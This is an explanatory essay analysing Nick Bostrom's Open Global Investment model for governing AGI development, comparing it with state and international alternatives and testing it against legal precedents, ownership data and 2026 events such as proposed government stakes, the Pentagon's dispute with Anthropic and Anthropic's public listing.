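# Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment Model for Developing AGI

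## The proposal and the projects it is an alternative to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. A few large companies, mainly American and Chinese, are trying to build it. Much of the sizeable literature on who should be in charge of this effort recommends something new, such as a secret national programme or an international laboratory. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recommends something close to what already exists, which he calls open global investment (OGI). Ordinary corporations would develop AGI, by which he means AI capable enough to transform the economy, the labour market and national security. People, funds and governments anywhere in the world could buy shares in those corporations. Each company's host government, that of the country where it is legally based, would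 regulate the company and promise not to seize it.

Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to bring the risks of advanced AI to general readers, and he now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded. He published version 1.0 of the OGI paper on 10 July 2025. Version 1.11 followed in August, when Ben Pace republished it on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been discussed. The forum copy still carried that version number in May 2026. Both versions describe the core features and the main example in the same words, but the later one adds footnotes on government veto shares and state investment funds.

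In a preamble for LessWrong, Bostrom denied having "a very high level of conviction" in his proposal and said he wanted it worked out so that people could compare it with other options. He added in the comments that he could easily imagine coming to favour a different approach. His home page, in the March 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki's *Nick Bostrom's Homepage*, still listed a working paper, with the comment that AI development by market-traded corporations "has something to be said for it". So the claim to test is that OGI is better than the realistic alternatives, which could be true even if OGI is a bad way to develop AGI.

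### The rivals

The proposal has three main rivals, each named after a historical project. The descriptions of them below are Bostrom's, and he argues against all three.

A Manhattan project for AGI would copy the secret wartime programme in which the United States built the atomic bomb. The US government would nationalise AGI development, fund it and run it within the national security apparatus, probably in competition with a similar project in China. Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) for this view.

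A CERN for AGI would be a civilian project to develop advanced AI that several governments jointly fund, staff and control. Membership could be limited to Western allies or open to all countries. The name refers to the European physics organisation that built and operates the Large Hadron Collider.

An Intelsat for AGI is the most businesslike of the three. Intelsat was a treaty organisation, with headquarters in Washington, whose members built a global satellite communications network. Member countries were its shareholders. They put in money and received a return on it, and their voting power was proportional to how much they invested and how much they used the system. In practice it was messier than that: a second chamber gave every country one vote regardless of investment, some decisions needed supermajorities, and the United States dominated the early years before other members gained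 ground. In an AGI version governments would again hold the shares, whereas OGI would let private individuals and companies in as well. (Intelsat itself eventually became a private company, and its shares traded publicly from 2013 to 2020.)

### What the model consists of

Bostrom lists five core features:

1. Wide international shareholding.
2. A lower risk of expropriation, which is a government's taking of a company's property or value by seizure, forced sale or confiscatory tax.
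3. Corporate governance stronger than the usual kind.
4. A government framework for responsible AI development, or a partnership between state and company, or both.
5. Further international agreements, to whatever extent they are desirable and feasible.

The fifth only allows for later additions. The first two matter most, and they depend on each other, since few people will pay much for a share in a company that the state will take as soon as it succeeds.

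Bostrom illustrates the model with an imagined firm called AGI Corp, which is based in the United States and is the only leading AGI developer. It is listed on a stock exchange and may be a standard corporation or a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter obliges it to pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns. Individuals around the world and sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that states own) buy shares, and if there is an initial public offering, its terms spread ownership widely. There are several share classes, so a buyer can have a full claim on profits with little voting power. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of strategic rivals, may also buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any single country. Ideally, nonprofits with a remit to benefit all of humanity hold a significant block of shares.

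AGI Corp is a large company with an unusually broad set of shareholders. More unusually, cooperating governments help it reach AGI first and with a big lead. They can offer subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory waivers, and they can pass rules that hold its competitors back, for instance by restricting their access to advanced AI chips. Official backing should also lower its cost of capital. AGI Corp can buy its competitors too, and the US government could agree to waive antitrust enforcement.

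The company also gets more supervision than a typical large firm. Its charter provides for a stronger board, which might meet more often and have its own resources for internal oversight. The host government can still legislate to forbid products it considers unsafe, halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards, and require vetting of technical staff to guard against spies. But the government's leaders pledge at the outset, and periodically afterwards, not to nationalise AGI Corp or tax it to the point of confiscation. Ideally, laws and treaties back the pledge, and AGI Corp arranges its legal structure and data centres so that seizure would be difficult and costly.

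The description so far is of the single-company version, OGI-1. In OGI-N, where several AGI companies compete, the provisions on state help and on buying up competitors do not apply. Bostrom does not favour either version, but OGI-N clearly resembles the present more closely, which is why he can call the status quo an imperfect and partial approximation of his model. When he made the comparison in June 2025, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, in the dominant designer of AI chips, and in the leading chip foundries and data-centre operators. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private, but he thought large institutions from friendly countries could probably negotiate a stake, and others could get diluted exposure through listed investors such as SoftBank. The main thing missing was the model's assurances against seizure.

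Because current arrangements are already close to OGI, Bostrom thinks the model may matter more as a reason to resist moves away from them, especially nationalisation, than as a programme of reform. He intends it only for the period before full superintelligence. After that, governance may need fundamental changes, and decision-makers may have superintelligent advisers to help them. Any lasting value of OGI would come from reaching that point with less conflict and with influence and profits somewhat better distributed.

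### The feasibility argument

Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. First, laws and norms that protect property are old and entrenched, and he expects them to hold up better than rules invented for AGI. Second, wide ownership gives powerful people at home and abroad a personal stake in leaving the company alone, offers rival states an alternative to hostility, and spreads the gains further than a national project would. Third, the model has a realistic chance of happening, given what powerful people want, the state of geopolitics, and the possibility that AGI is only a few years away. He calls an arrangement incentive-compatible when those who could block it have reason to accept and keep it.

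Much of the comparison between OGI and its rivals concerns feasibility, starting with how existing companies would react. Their leaders, employees and investors would presumably resist a plan that took the work away from them, whereas OGI would leave the companies in business. A Manhattan project would take the work away directly. A CERN or an Intelsat would do so by making private competition hopeless, if it had enough money and legal privilege to dominate the field. An Intelsat could hire the companies as contractors, but Bostrom doubts that contract work would appeal much to firms now pursuing AGI for themselves.

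Going public also has drawbacks for developers, and in an appendix Bostrom explains why several of the leading ones had so far chosen to stay private. A public listing brings disclosure rules that could reveal strategy to competitors, whistleblower provisions, activist shareholders, more exposure to lawsuits, and possibly a loss of founders' control. The direct cost of compliance, around $100 million a year, seems minor to him for a firm worth hundreds of billions. He suggests ways around these problems, such as special share classes, a listed holding company that owns part of a still-private developer, exemptions from the securities regulator, or a listing abroad. Some of these make OGI easier to accept by leaving founders with more control, which somewhat weakens the wide distribution of power that OGI is meant to achieve.

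A bigger problem is that the consent argument fits OGI-N far better than OGI-1. In the AGI Corp scenario, a single company wins the government's favour, while the others face hostile regulation and then a takeover. Their shareholders would at least get paid, but it is hard to see why these companies would fight this any less than nationalisation, and their opposition would come at the start, when the plan most needs support.

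The argument about money is stronger. A clearly dominant AGI project would be very expensive, and many governments would struggle to pay for their share of an Intelsat-style project, let alone a whole Manhattan project. Under OGI, the money comes from private investors and existing state funds, such as public pension funds. The argument is supported by the fact that private investors were already funding the leading developers when Bostrom wrote. But he expected fewer private investors to be able to provide enough money as costs rose into the hundreds of billions of dollars, which is one reason a company might want to list its shares publicly.

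Bostrom also argues that OGI could start sooner than its rivals, because company law already exists and treaties take a long time. He points to the United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which proposed only a scientific panel, capacity-building programmes and some coordination. Moving from there to an agency like the one that oversees nuclear technology might take years or decades. An AGI corporation could begin under ordinary company law, collect pledges from governments as it went, and gain the protection of a treaty if one ever became possible. He concludes that OGI "can be implemented immediately". This is true of the part that is already in place, but the assurances that distinguish OGI from the status quo could take longer. Officials can make informal promises quickly, but Congress would have to pass any statute and other countries would have to agree to any treaty,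 and those are the slow processes that count against the rivals.

Bostrom's last practical objection is that a CERN for AGI would struggle to keep secrets, a problem particle physicists do not have. It would draw staff from all over the world, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection, and he asks how anyone could stop them from stealing insights, code or models before these were safe to release. The difficulty would be worst in a fully global project, but he thinks even a broad coalition of allies would find it daunting. This seems right as a point against CERN. It is less clear how much it favours OGI, because spreading data centres across several countries, which he suggests as protection against expropriation, also gives thieves more places to try. He even mentions moving model weights (a trained model's learned parameters) offshore. He acknowledges the conflict, saying that AGI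 Corp should disperse its data centres only as far as security permits, but the company would still have to decide how to balance security against protection from expropriation.

Supporters of an international project could reply that politics may change and make one possible. Bostrom answers that if the United States and China would both close their own programmes for a joint one, they might also accept an American company's lead, though he admits they might not. States could well be more willing to merge their efforts into a CERN-style project than into a foreign corporation, even one in which they could own shares.

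Bostrom also grants that an Intelsat-style project would have advantages in legitimacy and tax. People might see an official collaboration between governments as a more dignified way to bring humanity into a new era than a company, particularly a foreign one. By default, a firm's tax revenues go mainly to the country where it is incorporated, so US-OGI (the version hosted by the United States) favors the United States, while other governments would do better from an Intelsat whose profits reached them without American tax. The United States could offer foreign shareholders a concession, but he thinks other countries are more likely to get good terms under an Intelsat. These disadvantages wouldn't stop OGI from starting, since a company needs no foreign government's permission to sell shares. But they could make the offer less attractive to foreign governments, and the hope of calming rival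 states depends on its appeal to them.

### Two objections from the forum

One LessWrong reader asked whether the governance philosophy here was just to let the companies do as they liked. Bostrom replied that the government still acts in his model, by regulating companies or through a partnership that might amount to soft nationalisation (strong state influence over a company without full ownership), whereas in the rival models it would run the project itself or hand it to an international body. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of laissez-faire, since the host in the AGI Corp example is explicitly able to shut down development of more advanced models.

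Bostrom leaves the content of the rules for AI companies outside the paper's scope because, he says, they are not unique to OGI. A country with strict licensing and a country with almost no AI law could both host an OGI company. OGI specifies who owns the companies and who may overrule them, but not what anyone should require of them, so it does not explain how AGI will be made safe.

The second objection is more damaging because it starts from that openness. Another reader worried that the profit motive corrupts companies, as it did in tobacco and fossil fuels, and suggested tight international limits on how AI developers make money, combined with large public contracts and prizes for socially useful work. Bostrom answered that all this was consistent with OGI. The reader agreed that it was literally consistent, but pointed out that the paper argues for OGI partly on the grounds that it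 doesn't need massive government funding and is agreeable to the companies, so a policy that still let people buy shares but was very expensive for the public and angered the industry would be "part of a different story".

Bostrom responded that OGI lets governments spend money but doesn't require them to, and that some pension and sovereign wealth funds could buy shares more easily than a state could take back their money to pay for a Manhattan project. He also expected companies to object less to government investment than to being shut down, nationalised or outcompeted by the state.

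That deals with the spending but not really with the regulation. Companies may well prefer a strictly regulated OGI to nationalisation, but they can also hold out for the status quo, and every strict rule added to the model gives them more reason to. So one cannot credit OGI both with being acceptable to the industry and with whatever tough safety regime it is compatible with. How feasible it is depends on which rules come with it, and the paper does not specify them.

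### A side-by-side comparison

In October 2025 aisafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to general readers, published *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025). It includes a table that grades OGI-1, OGI-N, the three rivals and the status quo on seventeen features. The grades draw on Bostrom's opinions where he had expressed one and on the site's own judgement "in many places", but the table doesn't mark which are which. The selection below adds a last column that distinguishes them, based on comparing the grades with what Bostrom wrote.

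| Feature | OGI-1 | OGI-N | Manhattan | CERN | Intelsat | Status quo | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents' openness to it | Medium | Medium-high | Low | Low | Low | High | Ranking against rivals Bostrom's, grades Algon's |
| Massive government funding | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Bostrom's |
| Time to set up | Months | Months | Years | Years | Years | None | Ranking Bostrom's, durations Algon's |
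| Difficulty of securing intellectual property | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium | Bostrom's for international projects, otherwise Algon's |
| Who taxes the profits | Host | Host | N/A | N/A | Participating governments | Host | Bostrom's for OGI and Intelsat |
| New rules, norms and laws needed | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Algon's |
| Discouragement of other projects | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | Low | Algon's |
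| Ability to enforce safety standards | Medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Low | Algon's |

Algon's table mostly restates Bostrom's argument on funding, speed and the attitude of incumbents without his hedges, so it should not count as independent support on those points. Bostrom holds that a CERN-style project would need a more bespoke and less tested legal structure than a corporation does, yet Algon gives OGI and all three alternatives the same grade for new rules and laws. The grades for discouraging other projects are also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's view that a Manhattan project would give rival powers a stronger incentive to build their own AGI, unless that row refers to private companies at home.

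Algon ranks OGI above the status quo but below all its rivals on enforcing safety standards. Algon gives no argument for this ranking, and Bostrom offers no equivalent ranking. If Algon's ranking is right, a government that chose OGI because it was easier to achieve would be accepting somewhat weaker control over safety.

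## Whether property rights would bind the host government

The host government would have most reason to seize shares in an AGI company when they were worth most. Owning shares won't reassure a rival state that expects them to be seized. For Bostrom, investors, ideally including those in rival countries, need reasonable grounds to believe beforehand that the host will respect their property rights. In the full version of the model, the host therefore gives up options it has now. It could, for instance, rule out nationalising the company, imposing punitive taxes on it, and forcing foreign shareholders to sell.

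### Why AGI companies are more exposed than arms makers

The United States already relies on private companies for its defence. Shareholders own Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Northrop Grumman, and the government typically holds no stake, but it controls these firms more tightly than almost any others. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance and what technology they may share with foreigners, and places staff in their plants. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make a company disclose its capabilities and put government orders first. A federal committee also reviews foreign investment and can block a purchase, cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' votes.

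Investors in such a firm could reasonably fear that the government would effectively expropriate them. Bostrom thinks the contractors have mostly avoided this by lobbying heavily, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts. AGI companies could try the same, but he expects them to be more vulnerable. Their profits might be enormous, they would employ few people relative to their market value, and voters might blame them for mass unemployment. An AGI company could ward off a shutdown by warning about Chinese competition, but that argument protects its owners less, because a government worried about China might decide to run the company itself.

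The committee's existing powers are also a problem for the model, because they let the host stop foreigners from having control without nationalising anything. Bostrom accepts that investors from countries under sanctions, or on bad terms with the United States, might need special waivers.

### Six kinds of protection

Bostrom suggests six ways to reassure investors:

1. Officials and company leaders can publicly pledge to respect shareholders' interests.
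2. The company can lobby and build public support, so that it can resist later calls for nationalisation.
3. It can use legal structures such as an overseas holding company for some of its intellectual property, as oil and mining firms do in unstable countries, and governments can add treaties.
4. It can keep data centres and model weights abroad.
5. It can install technical controls that let foreign countries resist a seizure.
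6. It can give influential people at home and abroad a financial reason to oppose one.

Pledges and lobbying cost little and could start at once, but they are weakest when investors need them most. A new president can drop a predecessor's pledge, and lobbying may fail against a public that has lost its jobs.

Keeping assets abroad would make a seizure less rewarding for the host government, and Bostrom hopes this would discourage it from trying. But any other country with a data centre on its soil could seize it. Bostrom counts this as an advantage because it gives foreign governments a last resort if the United States breaks its word. For shareholders, it partly replaces the risk of expropriation by one government with the risk of expropriation by several. Model weights are also easy to copy, so keeping a set overseas would let the company continue elsewhere but would not stop the host from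 using the set at home.

The most unusual proposal is the technical one, in which each of M countries holds a cryptographic key and uses it to send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The data centres run only while they receive at least N valid messages. If nine countries hold keys and the threshold is four, any six countries can shut the data centres down by refusing to sign, but five cannot. In general, it takes M − N + 1 countries to force a halt, and the designers can choose that number. With nine keys and a threshold of eight, any two countries could do it.

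This cleverly divides a veto among states that don't trust one another, but the host still physically possesses the machines. Given time, its engineers might remove the control or copy the model to hardware without one. The switch would then only delay the host, which could matter a great deal in a fast race but very little in a slow one. Using the switch would also stop the company's income, hurting the shareholders the keyholders meant to protect. And the host would have to agree in advance to let a group of foreign governments turn off technology its security might depend on. It is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to that without getting something very large in return.

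Unlike an ordinary company with good lawyers, OGI would also be protected by influential shareholders. Bostrom compares the idea to multinationals that bring in prominent local families as co-investors before building something expensive in a risky country. These families help because they have influence with the government that might seize the investment. American shareholders would have that influence in Washington, but foreign ones would have much less. The government could avoid most of the domestic opposition by forcing out only the foreigners and letting Americans keep their shares.

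### Constitutional rights and treaties

Bostrom argues that the US Constitution protects a shareholder better than a treaty would protect a member of an AGI version of CERN or Intelsat.

Bostrom's first example is the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 that Britain and the United States would share atomic technology, and that full cooperation would continue after the war unless both sides ended it. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off, and the British had to recreate the technology at great expense. These were agreements between leaders, not treaties ratified by the Senate, so the case is also a reason to doubt the informal pledges on his list.

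Ratified treaties are somewhat safer, but American courts apply a last-in-time rule, under which a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. If Congress orders the United States to withdraw from a treaty, the other parties have no remedy in American courts. Some treaties also have no domestic effect unless Congress passes a further law. Bostrom's example of a broken treaty is the Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868), which guaranteed the Sioux exclusive rights to the Black Hills of South Dakota. Prospectors found gold there, and the army seized the land in 1876–77.

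Property has firmer protection because the Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes it. An ordinary statute cannot repeal that, and foreign shareholders can sue under it too. Bostrom acknowledges that the government has frozen or seized foreign-owned assets under emergency and wartime laws, though often with court review or later compensation. Japanese Americans also lost property when the government interned them during the Second World War, and in 1988 Congress approved payments of $20,000 to each survivor.

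Bostrom seems right that a constitutional right is harder to remove than a treaty. But the Fifth Amendment lets the government take property as long as it pays, so a nationalisation at a fair price would be lawful. Shareholders would be compensated but would lose their votes. That might be acceptable to a pension fund, but a rival state would lose much of its reason to invest, since OGI is supposed to offer such states a say in how the first AGI is built as well as a share of the profits. The price is also a problem. If investors had already marked the shares down because they feared a seizure, and the government paid market value shortly before a breakthrough, that fear would have reduced the compensation. Courts also do not ordinarily treat a tax as a taking, so the amendment gives little protection against the punitive taxes that Bostrom wants the host to renounce.

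The Fort Laramie case shows the same weakness. In 1980, about a century after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled that it had been an illegal taking and awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused the money, which has grown to around $2 billion, because they want the land. Bostrom uses the case to show that treaties are fragile, but it also shows that the remedy for a violated property right can come late and in a form the owners do not want.

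### What the court decided about gold

Bostrom also cites a case from the Great Depression as a rare override of property rights. Many contracts and bonds then contained gold clauses, which promised payment in gold coin of a fixed weight to protect lenders if the dollar fell. Congress cancelled these clauses in June 1933. Bostrom says the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation five to four in *Perry v. United States* because of Congress's power over currency.

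The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned differently in *Perry v. United States* (1935). John Perry owned a $10,000 government bond from 1918. The government had since reduced the gold content of the dollar, so he asked for $16,931.25 in the new currency to make up the difference. The Treasury offered $10,000. The court sided with Perry on the question of power, holding that Congress "went beyond the congressional power" when it cancelled the clause in the government's own bonds. It reasoned that if Congress could ignore such a promise whenever it became inconvenient, the credit of the United States would be an illusory pledge.

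Perry still got nothing extra, because the court ruled that he could recover only what he had lost, and he had not shown that his $10,000 bought less than before. His gold would have been worth more abroad, but Congress had lawfully restricted gold exports and there was no free market in gold at home. The court said that paying him the larger sum would be "an unjustified enrichment".

Bostrom's description fits the companion case better. In *Norman v. B. & O. R. Co.*, decided the same day, the court held that Congress could cancel gold clauses in private contracts. *Gold Clause Cases* (Wilson, 2022) also summarises the decisions together as allowing Congress to void various gold contracts, which accurately describes their practical effect. The four dissenters thought that effect was what mattered. McReynolds, writing for them, warned of "confiscation of property rights and repudiation of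 national obligations".

The correction helps Bostrom's argument in one way, because it suggests that a formal promise by the United States can bind a later Congress. That might be a reason to give investors assurances in contracts and not only in statutes or speeches. But the ruling was about borrowed money, and a court might not extend it to a promise never to nationalise a company.

*Perry* is worse for investors on remedies than Bostrom's version. The government broke a binding promise but paid no damages, because its other, lawful measures had removed the market in which the promise was worth more. A host could try something similar by first restricting who may own AGI shares or where the company may sell its products, and then arguing that shareholders had lost little. The analogy is imperfect, since Perry sued for breach of contract and not for a taking. The justices also observed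 that Congress need not let anyone sue the government over its contracts. Without a remedy in court, they wrote, the obligation remains "binding upon the conscience of the sovereign", which gives a foreign investor little protection.

### American and Chinese promises

One LessWrong commenter argued that the legal details did not matter because Donald Trump had ensured that the US government could not credibly guarantee anything, which made the plan unacceptable to foreign governments. Bostrom called this an overstatement. He replied that international investors still wanted American assets, and that the yield on 30-year government bonds, which would rise if lenders feared default, was not especially high by historical standards. He argued that if people still trusted US financial commitments and property law after losing faith in other US commitments, that would support his preference for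 basing the model on property rights.

The commenter replied that he owned American assets himself but had no faith in the United States. He compared himself to a fund manager who buys into a bubble because he can't risk missing next year's gains. He also thought an American crash would bring down everyone else, and that the United States would probably recover first.

The bond market is fair evidence that people trust some American promises, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, where a state would need far more confidence than a bondholder does. A nervous bondholder can sell the same day, whereas a state that slows its own AGI programme because it owns shares in an American company may be unable to catch up if the United States breaks its word.

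Another reader objected to Bostrom's claim that the model is geographically neutral. China is the second most likely home for a leading AGI company, and the reader described its property law as weaker and more arbitrary, with more party interference and less independent corporate governance. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version of OGI would by definition give foreign investors reasonably reliable assurances. Such a version still seemed to him more attractive than a Chinese company without those assurances or a Chinese Manhattan project. By this reasoning, the reader's points made a Chinese version less likely but did not make it less desirable.

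Bostrom's reply is logically correct, but he recommends OGI partly because it has a realistic chance of happening, so a low probability counts against it. The same reply would also work if nobody trusted the United States, since US-OGI would still be desirable, though unlikely.

### Government stakes in 2026

State ownership became a practical question in June 2026. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Trump said the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Anthropic was not taking part. Trump had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for giving the public shares in AI companies, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026).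 Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026) reports that Trump was still pursuing the idea later that month.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company (Reuters, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly wanted the other leading developers to do the same (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as early. Later in the summer, Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) still discussed the fund as a proposal.

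None of this in itself conflicts with OGI. Bostrom lists buying stock as one way a host government may help a company, and he thinks some state ownership could make the public less resentful of the company. Whether a government stake fits the model depends on how the government gets the shares and what powers come with them. He classes a "golden share", which gives the state a veto over certain decisions, as a form of soft nationalisation that would move the company away from the model but not entirely outside it.

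A donation is harder to classify than a purchase. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation Stan gives, and existing shareholders would bear the cost. If the company offers the shares freely, the government has taken nothing and owes no compensation. But a company might offer them because it fears what the government will do otherwise. Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, among other things. The Fifth Amendment gives investors little protection against a gift that their own company makes under pressure, and Bostrom's list of commitments doesn't clearly cover it.

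Stan reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have half. Half of OpenAI would be worth $425 billion at the same valuation. A government that bought the shares from willing sellers would not be expropriating anyone, though with half the votes it would come close to controlling the company. The model is meant to rule out taking the shares without payment.

The model excludes outright nationalisation, even with compensation. Supporters of nationalisation may appeal to democratic legitimacy, or hope that it would stop companies from cutting corners on safety to get ahead. Bostrom replies that it would leave every other country without a share or a vote, and would push foreign powers to compete with the project or sabotage it. He also fears concentrated power in a project that the security services run out of public view. These are reasonable objections to full state ownership,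 but they have less force against a 5% public stake, or even Sanders's half, since foreigners could still own the rest.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over military contracts also tested the relationship between host government and company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In February 2026, after negotiations failed, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk.

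The government had used two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "illegal and baseless" and called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

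The government did not expropriate Anthropic. It took no shares and imposed no special tax, and OGI allows a government to decline to buy a company's products. Bostrom wants officials to promise to respect a company's independence as well as its property, and punishing a company for its views would break that promise. But the government's actions would not have broken the three specific commitments he suggests, against nationalisation, punitive taxes and forced sales. The host can seriously damage a company without touching anyone's shares, and the owners have no claim to compensation merely because a customer has left. Anthropic's victory in California rested on the rule against punishing a critic, not on property law.

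## Who would own and control the companies

Even if the host kept all its promises, it would protect only the rights that come with the shares, and in AGI Corp those rights would depend on the class of share.

In Bostrom's example, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10, and a class C share 1,000, and all three classes share in the profits. These figures are illustrative, and he doesn't say how many shares of each class there would be. If AGI Corp issued 90 million A shares, 9 million B shares and 1 million C shares, each with the same claim on profits, the A shares would have 90 million votes, the B shares another 90 million, and the C shares 1 billion. Class C would then get 1% of the profits and about 85% of the votes, while class A would get 90% of the profits and less than 8% of the votes.

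Bostrom would ideally like both profits and votes to be widely distributed. But he suggests that everyone might be able to buy class A shares, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some class C shares going to founders and other key parties. In a footnote he adds that the United States could offer the right to buy class C shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports to its rivals. This offer would give the United States useful leverage, but it conflicts with the aim of calming those rivals, because a state subject to the export controls could buy a share of the profits but very little voting power.

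### The fairness argument

Bostrom disputes the common assumption that a government project represents the public better than a private company does. A nationalised American project would exclude non-Americans, who are about 95.8% of the world's population, from ownership and influence. It would also exclude countries that produce 74% of the world's output, or 85% after adjusting for purchasing power. Under OGI, anyone with some savings and access to a broker could invest.

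He backs this up with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is calculated from the Lorenz curve, which plots the cumulative share of the total against the cumulative fraction of the world's people, ordered from those with the least to those with the most. If B is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B.

For the national project, Bostrom assumes that all Americans have equal stakes and everyone else has nothing. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then climbs in a straight line to 100%. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B is 0.021 and the Gini coefficient is 0.958, which he rounds to 0.96.

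For OGI, Bostrom uses the distribution of shares around the world, which nobody measures precisely. The Gini coefficient for all wealth was 0.889 in 2022, and he guesses that it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for shares, because they are more concentrated than other wealth. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, own 54% of the country's public equities but only about 35% of its wealth. On these figures, OGI is a little less unequal than the national project, even though he assumes the latter is as equal as possible among Americans.

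The comparison assumes that people would own AGI companies in the same proportions as they own shares in general. It also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Americans who own no stocks would get less under OGI than under an equally shared national project, while people abroad who own many would get more. Someone without savings in a poor country would get nothing directly from either. Bostrom acknowledges that people in lower-income countries would each have very little influence, but says they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives.

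That reply depends on which alternative he has in mind. If the citizens of a group of countries share a project equally and everyone else gets nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 minus the group's share of the world's population. Any state project covering more than 8% to 10% of humanity would therefore spread ownership at least as equally as world share ownership does. The United States and the European Union together have almost 10%. So the argument works against a Manhattan project but not against a CERN or an Intelsat with a broad membership. Bostrom accepts that a project run by the United Nations, for example, could be more inclusive than OGI, so his case for OGI over international projects depends on feasibility rather than fairness.

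### Taxes and funds

Bostrom thinks taxes widen OGI's advantage substantially. The host would tax the company's profits, and other countries would tax their own residents' dividends and capital gains, so some of the money would reach people who own no shares. The foreign taxes clearly support his case, but the host's taxes support it less, because a US government would spend most of that revenue on Americans, the same 4.2% of humanity who would benefit from a national project. If several AGI companies compete, customers everywhere may also gain from lower prices, which a monopoly would not offer, whether it was a company or a national project.

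Funds could spread ownership further. Pension funds and index funds already hold shares for millions of savers, and Bostrom suggests that governments, sovereign wealth funds, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest. These institutions could then use their own democratic procedures to decide how to vote. This would help people in poor countries the most, but their governments have the least money to buy shares.

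A fund also passes on profits more reliably than influence. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares them to elected representatives, since savers choose where to put their money and leave the decisions to others. The comparison is fair up to a point, but most people choose an index fund for its fees and returns, and they cannot vote out managers who vote badly.

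Bostrom also considers whether wide ownership matters if AGI makes the world astronomically rich. If one person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. He argues against relying on this because the wealth might not arrive, people might become less generous after such a change, and some people want to be better off than others, which no amount of wealth can provide for everyone. A block of shares might also reassure a nervous government today, while a promise of future galaxies would do little.

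### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, which was private when Bostrom wrote, sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's closing notice (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion ordinary shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven companies paid another $26 billion for shares without ordinary voting rights. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, described the offering as the largest ever.

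Anthropic is a useful test of the model because, much like AGI Corp, it is a Delaware public benefit corporation with several share classes. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) uses the final prospectus to show how votes and board seats are divided.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
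| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders (a single share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
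| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The founders' share separates votes from profits even more completely than Bostrom's class C does. It gives its owners a fixed 50.1% of the general vote, which issuing more ordinary shares cannot reduce, but no claim on profits. The founders could still profit from ordinary stock, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reported that they were selling $1.75 billion of it. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, concluded that nobody would be able to outvote the seven founders.

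Ordinary shares would give rival states much less influence than Bostrom hopes to offer them. A foreign government that bought 20% of these shares would have just under 10% of the general vote. Even if it somehow bought all of them, it could still be outvoted on any matter decided by a simple majority.

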